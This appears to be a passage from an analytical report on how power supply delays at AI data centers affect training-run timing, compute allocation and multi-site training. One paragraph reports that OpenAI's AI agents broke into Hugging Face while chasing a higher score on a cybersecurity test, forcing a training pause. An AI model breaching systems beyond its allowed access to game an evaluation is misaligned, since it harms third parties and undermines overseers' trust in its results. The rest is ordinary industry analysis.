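Abilene is weaker evidence for this than it first appears. In Epoch AI's satellite record, the gas plant appears complete in March 2026, two months before the third and fourth buildings are thought to have started, so a wait for turbines doesn't explain why the later buildings were slow. New Mexico and New Jersey are much better examples because in both places a failed permit or missing pipeline forced the developer to redesign the power plant. The claim about unproven designs is also too strong. xAI has run hundreds of megawatts of on-site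 generation near Memphis, and Holbrook and colleagues expect about 3 GW of American data center capacity to run on on-site power by the end of 2026.

Cleanview is right that large off-grid plants are hard to run. At Colossus 1, demand swung by 10 to 20 MW several times a second, enough to wear out turbine shafts. xAI uses batteries to smooth out these swings. Fuel cells also need storage to handle swings in demand. Project Jupiter may need about 1.6 GW of supercapacitors, which release stored energy very quickly, while the largest existing installation is 58 MW. Holbrook and colleagues report these problems and still conclude that on-site power is worth it.

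Both organizations have something to sell. SemiAnalysis offers subscriptions to its energy forecasts, and Cleanview published its article alongside a report on on-site power.

Gillett would rather fix the grid. He blames a first-come, first-served queue that holds valuable projects behind less important ones, and rules that give no credit to users willing to cover their own needs for short periods. Where flexible service is available, it is much cheaper in the model than building a gas plant. In the middle case of the Duke study by Norris and colleagues, new users give up 0.5% of their yearly energy. At $16 million per megawatt, that loss costs $80 million a year per gigawatt, or $400 million over five years, compared with $5 billion for a gas plant. Batteries or backup generators for long emergencies would add to the cost of flexible service.

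But a faster queue won't help much if projects that finish their studies are never built. In PJM, about 57 GW of generation has cleared its studies and received or signed a connection agreement, according to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues. Since 2020, projects totaling about 24 GW have been canceled after signing, mostly because of problems with permits, supply chains and financing. The researchers agree that flexible demand could free up tens of gigawatts and that a better grid would be the best outcome for everyone, but they doubt that regulators will move fast enough. That is a good reason for a lab choosing a site in 2026 to have its own generation, but not for a government to neglect the grid.

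Texas is already combining grid power with on-site generation. Under one of ERCOT's new arrangements, a 1,000 MW site with its own generation could connect on the condition that it never takes more than 100 MW from the grid. Another lets a site connect at full size without its own generation if ERCOT can reduce the site's demand when transmission lines are full. As these arrangements spread, fewer developers will have to choose between grid power and their own gas generation.

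To settle the dispute, researchers would need to compare grid-powered and on-site projects of similar size in the same regions. They would need records of when each developer first asked for power, what date it was promised, and when it received its first power and its full supply. Utilities publish little of this, and the research firms sell much of what they collect.

A cruder test is how much of the equipment on order ends up running. With the spare capacity that Rabobank assumes for off-grid sites, 75 GW of equipment could support about 45 to 54 GW of demand. S&P Global expects only 22 to 32 GW of on-site generation to be running by 2030, while SemiAnalysis expects on-site supply to pass 40 GW by 2028. If less than 20 GW is running at the end of 2028, binding orders will have been a poor guide to how much gets built.

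OpenAI's campus in Shackelford County, Texas, should provide evidence sooner. It has 1.4 GW of planned IT power, more than 500 gas engines and no grid connection, and in September 2026 Holbrook and colleagues expected it to start operating imminently. If it reaches full power during 2027 and stays up about 99% of the time, that would strongly undercut Cleanview's doubts about scale. The money spent on faster power will have bought very little if the engines are ready but the buildings are still half empty, as happened for a time at Abilene.

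## What power delays do to the timing of training runs

A late grid connection costs a lab money however it planned to use the site, but it does not always delay the lab's next model. Releasing a model takes several months of work after a site gets power, and a lab with other powered sites can do much of that work there. The main training run is often easy to move because most such runs are now small compared with the largest sites. Experiments and customers' requests use far more computing than the main run, so a late connection affects them most.

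### From energization to release

Once the power is on, technicians install the racks, connect them to electricity, cooling and the network, and run test programs to find faulty parts. Epoch AI judged that three months was enough to bring 50,000 Nvidia GB200 chips into service in Abilene's first building.

Testing matters because a single faulty chip can stop a training run. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) counts 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on 16,384 chips, or about one every three hours. At the same failure rate per chip, a run on 100,000 chips would stop about every half hour.

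Researchers then run experiments, training small models to compare data, designs and settings, and larger ones to check that the best ideas still work at scale. In pretraining, the new model learns to predict text from an enormous collection. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks such as writing code, and training strengthens whatever led to good results. Before release, safety testers look for dangerous abilities and bad behavior.

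| Step | What it needs | Can it move if the site is late? |
|---|---|---|
| Installing and testing chips | Power and cooling in the building | Only if the lab sends the chips elsewhere |
| Experiments | Many clusters, mostly small | Easily, if other sites have free chips |
| Pretraining | One large cluster, or several with fast links | Yes, to another large site |
| Reinforcement learning | Many chips making attempts, fewer updating the model | Mostly, since several sites can make attempts |
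| Safety tests | Modest computing and a lot of staff time | Easily |
| Serving customers | Many chips for as long as the model is on sale | Easily, if other sites have free chips |

xAI's Grok 3 is a rare case with public dates for several of these steps. The first 100,000 chips at Colossus 1 were online by early September 2024. Musk announced on January 3, 2025 that pretraining was complete, and xAI released the model on February 17. The whole sequence took about five and a half months and ended before the site's 150 MW substation started operating. Without the mobile turbines, xAI would have needed another site or a much smaller run.

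The steps after training can take longer than the training itself. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), charts that Anthropic published in December 2026 include internal models from August, September and November that it had not released. The August model had gone unreleased for at least three months, so getting power a month earlier might not have brought it to customers any sooner.

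Safety problems can also interrupt training at a site with plenty of power. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman said the breach forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The Rundown AI, a newsletter, reports that OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning that August, possibly the same one. OpenAI also estimated that monitoring its models adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run them, so closer oversight increases demand for chips and the power to run them.

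### How long a training run takes

Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations (single additions or multiplications) to train, according to Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that the total includes reinforcement learning. A commenter there points out that Anthropic's largest models could have used more, because the claim covers only "most" models.

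The length of a run depends on the number of operations, the top speed of the chips and their utilization, which is the share of that speed they achieve in practice:

*time* = *operations* / (*top speed* × *utilization*)

Epoch AI estimates that all eight buildings at Abilene can together perform 2.02 × 10^21 8-bit operations a second. At 30% utilization, a run of 10^26 operations would take

10^26 / (2.02 × 10^21 × 0.3) ≈ 165,000 seconds, or 1.9 days

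Many training runs use 16-bit numbers for at least some of the work. These are more precise, but the chips process them at half the speed, so the run would take 3.8 days. The table applies the same method to larger runs and to a single building.

| Size of run | Whole Abilene site, 8-bit | Whole site, 16-bit | One building, 8-bit | One building, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations | 2 days | 4 days | 15 days | 31 days |
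| 10^27 operations | 19 days | 38 days | 5 months | 10 months |
| 5 × 10^27 operations | 3 months | 6 months | 2 years | 4 years |

A lab could therefore have trained a typical 2026 Claude model in two to four weeks using one of Abilene's eight buildings. Spread over 90 days, the same run would need only about 17 MW of IT power at 8-bit precision or 35 MW at 16-bit. The late opening of Abilene's last buildings could hardly have prevented a run of this size, but it could have prevented one 50 times larger, which would occupy the whole site for at least three months.

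Reinforcement learning takes longer than these figures imply because chips spend much of it generating text, which uses less of their peak speed. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15% to 35% utilization for pretraining and 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning, though their technical appendix uses 1% to 10% for the latter. If half of a 10^26 FLOP run were reinforcement learning at 5% utilization, the run would take almost a week on the whole Abilene site in 8-bit arithmetic, or a month at 1%.

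### Why labs still run short

The final training run is a small part of a lab's computing bill. At the March 2026 price of $2.35 an hour for a one-year H100 rental, a run of 10^26 operations at 30% utilization would cost about $110 million in 8-bit precision or $220 million in 16-bit. The higher figure is 2.5% of the $8.9 billion Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026.

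Published estimates of how AI companies divide their computing are rough, but they agree that final runs take a minority of it.

| Company and period | Research and training | Serving customers | Final runs as a share of research and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | About $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 9.6% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About half of its computing | About half | No estimate |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | About $2.7 billion | No estimate |
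| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | Most of $8.9 billion | Less than a third | No estimate |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | Not given | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | Not given | 12.3% |

The last column comes from Denain and Wu, who compared the spending of OpenAI and two Chinese companies with the estimated cost of training their released models. MiniMax's high share depends heavily on one video model, whose training could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. OpenAI's 2025 split is from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and Anthropic's 2026 split is from *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). Epoch AI calculated Anthropic's 2025 cost of serving customers from the company's reported revenue and profit margin.

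These are shares of spending, and a dollar spent on research probably buys fewer operations than a dollar spent on a final run. Chips sit idle between experiments and while jobs restart or engineers debug. Labs also spend heavily on generating training data and on models they never release, including runs that fail.

Researchers can't do all their experiments on small clusters. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help large models much more than small ones. In Davidson's hypothetical example, a design makes training only 1.1 times as efficient in a small run but four times as efficient in one 100,000 times larger. A lab that tested the design only at small scale might reject it.

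AI systems now do part of the research themselves, which adds to the demand for computing. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* tracked how the company allocated its computing over one week in July 2026. AI-driven work used about 12% of research and development computing, and safety work used about 6%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

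Training and customers share the same chips, and customer demand rises and falls during the day. Anthropic schedules training around peak hours to reduce costs, according to a source quoted in Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). If a new site opens late, the lab has to choose between slower research and tighter limits on customers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that a lab may have no right to do research on the chips that Amazon, Google or Microsoft use to serve its models to their own cloud customers.

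Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. Other companies were already using most of the rest, so a lab whose new site was delayed would have to outbid them for computing elsewhere.

### How much a delay slows research

A delay at one building matters less than a delay across all of a lab's sites. One building at Abilene holds 127,000 H100-equivalents, about 7% of the 1.74 million that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. OpenAI's power has roughly tripled every year, from 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 1.9 GW two years later. If a lab growing at that rate gets all its new capacity six months late, it has 42% less computing than it planned.

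Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model, originally by Ryan Greenblatt, that helps to translate this into slower research:

*P* ∝ *L*^0.55 × *C*^0.45

*P* is the pace of progress in AI software, *L* is research labor (human or AI), and *C* is computing for research. The table assumes that labor stays the same and that research loses the same share of its computing as every other use.

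| Delay to all new capacity | Computing below plan | Research slower by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 9% | 4% |
| 3 months | 24% | 12% |
| 6 months | 42% | 22% |
| 12 months | 67% | 39% |

Research slows by a smaller proportion than computing shrinks because researchers can choose experiments more carefully. The real loss could be greater if people and chips are poor substitutes, or if the lab takes the whole shortfall from research and none from its customers. AI labor also needs chips, so *L* would probably fall too.

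Some evidence suggests that a lack of computing is not holding research back much yet. The evaluation group METR, which had access to internal data, found in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. METR expected no significant shortage of computing for experiments over the next 12 months. But one researcher it interviewed was no longer limited by the speed of writing code and was "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute".

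Tadepalli argues that Anthropic avoided a shortage by giving its more productive researchers more chips. If so, METR's finding depends on new capacity continuing to arrive. Anthropic's spending on computing has been growing about fourfold a year, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. If its capacity grows as fast, a six-month delay to all new capacity would leave it with half the capacity it planned.

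### Which models came from which sites

Labs seldom name the site where they trained a model, so only a few cases connect a particular power supply to a particular release.

| Model | Site | Evidence for the link |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | Colossus 1, Memphis | xAI named the site |
| Grok 4 | Colossus 1, Memphis | xAI named the site and said it had 200,000 chips |
| GPT-5.5 | Abilene, Texas | OpenAI named the site |
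| Grok 5 | Colossus 2, Memphis area | Musk named the site in advance |
| Claude models | New Carlisle, Indiana | Anthropic uses the site, but the link to any particular model is inferred |

A lab can train a new model before its whole campus is running. OpenAI announced GPT-5.5 in April 2026, when only two of the eight buildings at Abilene were running. Those two could perform 10^26 8-bit operations in about eight days at 30% utilization. The wait for the other six may have delayed other work, but it did not delay GPT-5.5.

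Grok 5 is the most likely example of a model delayed because its site wasn't ready. Musk first promised it by the end of 2025, then by the first quarter of 2026. In January 2026 xAI said it was still training the model. The company had been installing turbines for Colossus 2 until December, so late power is a plausible cause, but this is inferred only from the dates. Musk also said Grok 5 has 6 trillion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), twice as many as Grok 4. A run that large could have been delayed for technical reasons even with full power.

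### Training across several sites

A lab can get around the power limit at one site by splitting a training run across several. Each site keeps a complete copy of the model and trains it on different data. After every step, the sites combine their updates so the copies stay identical. Google trained Gemini Ultra this way across several data centers in 2023, but few labs have a private network like Google's.

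Microsoft has built sites for this. In November 2025 it announced that it had linked its Fairwater data center in Atlanta with another in Wisconsin, about 700 miles away, over a dedicated fiber network. Each site gets power from its own region, so neither utility has to power a whole training run.

Bandwidth is a bigger problem than distance. Light takes about 6 milliseconds to travel 700 miles through fiber, which hardly matters if each training step takes a second or more. But if a model has 1 trillion parameters and the correction to each parameter takes two bytes, each site has to send 2 terabytes, or 16 terabits, after every step. That would take 1.6 seconds over a link that carries 10 terabits a second, and 16 seconds over one that carries 1 terabit a second. If the computing for one step takes two seconds, the faster link can almost keep up when some corrections are sent early, but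 with the slower link the chips would spend most of their time waiting.

Researchers have tried to solve this by making the sites communicate less often. In 2023, Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed DiLoCo, a method in which each site trains alone for hundreds of steps before the sites combine their results. If the sites in the example exchanged data every 500 steps, the 1-terabit link would add 16 seconds to 1,000 seconds of computing, or less than 2%.

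This method may produce a worse model because the copies drift apart between exchanges. In the original tests, training on eight groups of chips matched ordinary training with 500 times less communication, but the models had at most 400 million parameters. Zachary Charles and colleagues (2025) later tested models with up to 10 billion parameters and found that the method worked better as models grew. That is encouraging, but the largest frontier models are probably at least 100 times bigger than any they tested.

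Reinforcement learning is easier to split across sites than pretraining. Many sites can generate attempts at a task and send back the text, which is much smaller than a full set of corrections to the model. Each site needs a new copy of the model from time to time, but the copy it uses can be slightly out of date. In 2025 the startup Prime Intellect trained a 32-billion-parameter model this way on computers around the world. A lab could therefore use older or smaller sites for much of this work and save its best-connected chips for pretraining.

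The link between sites can also be late, as SpaceX found when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to its other campuses. Epoch AI argued in October 2025 that developers could spread a 10 GW run over sites thousands of kilometers apart, but it expected them to build campuses of several gigawatts first. This suggests that developers would rather wait for power at one site than manage a run across many.

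### Power forecasts and better algorithms

In August 2025, Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a nonprofit that works with utilities, forecast that the largest single training runs would draw 4 to 16 GW by 2030. They also projected that all AI computing worldwide would draw 100 GW if growth continued at the 2025 rate, as Gillett notes. If the forecast for single runs is right, power delays will limit training much more directly, since even 4 GW is more than three times Abilene's peak draw.

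Anthropic's figures make that forecast look high, at least for typical models. With chips as efficient as Abilene's, a 90-day run at 4 GW could perform about 1.6 × 10^28 operations at 8-bit speed, around 160 times the 10^26 limit that most of the 2026 Claude models stayed under. Runs would have to grow more than 3.5 times a year to get from that limit to 4 GW in four years, and even faster if chips become more efficient. But the forecast concerns the largest runs, which may already be well above 10^26.

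Models have also improved quickly without such growth. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said much of the recent gain came from better algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish thinks progress could speed up further as AI does more of the research, even if training runs don't get much larger.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. The test text was OpenAI's own code, and the recent trend depends on a few models. The loss figures alone also can't separate the effect of better algorithms from that of larger runs. Still, data center construction had been growing quickly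 all along, so it doesn't easily explain a sevenfold change.

Better algorithms reduce the power a lab needs to train a model of a given quality, but not necessarily the total power it wants, because each operation also becomes more valuable. A lab can use the power it saves to run more experiments, extend reinforcement learning, serve more customers or return to much larger training runs. When Epoch AI explained why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, it noted that companies had kept building infrastructure while the growth of training runs slowed. Labs therefore have room to scale up quickly if they decide larger runs are worthwhile.

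The algorithmic gains weaken the case for paying extra to get one giant site by a particular date. Labs still have strong reasons to want more powered capacity overall, and several medium-sized sites can supply much of it.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic delayed a training run for reasons unrelated to power. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

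Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. The small effect makes sense because Anthropic kept all its chips and continued smaller-scale research, so it can apply what it learned in the meantime when pretraining begins in January. The AI Futures Project favors a much longer slowdown (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

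Anthropic also had other training to do. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether the company had finished one pretraining run and would spend the pause on later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. Kaplan's charts make this plausible, since they include a November model well ahead of anything Anthropic had released.

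A delay can have a much larger effect if it stops a new model from helping with research. Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for its own AI research. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 14-day wait of this kind would delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) by 37 days. The total delay is longer than 14 days probably because the rule applies to every new model and each wait slows work on the next one.

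The estimate of 2 to 3 days is therefore a poor guide to the effect of a long power shortage. Anthropic could use its chips for other work during the six weeks, but a lab can't use chips that have no electricity. If all of Abilene lost power for six weeks, OpenAI would lose about 2.2 × 10^27 8-bit operations at 30% utilization, enough for 22 training runs of 10^26 operations each. Power delays also often last much longer than six weeks, and the lab can't decide when they end.

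The share of a lab's new capacity that is late matters as much as the length of the delay. If one building is late, a lab with spare chips elsewhere may lose only days, as in the Anthropic estimate. If all of its new capacity arrives six months late throughout a year, the simple model above implies that the lab would complete a little over nine months' worth of research in those 12 months, a loss of more than two and a half months. That figure is rough, and it measures research progress, not the arrival of dangerous capabilities. But even a quarter of that loss would be several times the effect that the AI Futures Project expects from Anthropic's delay.
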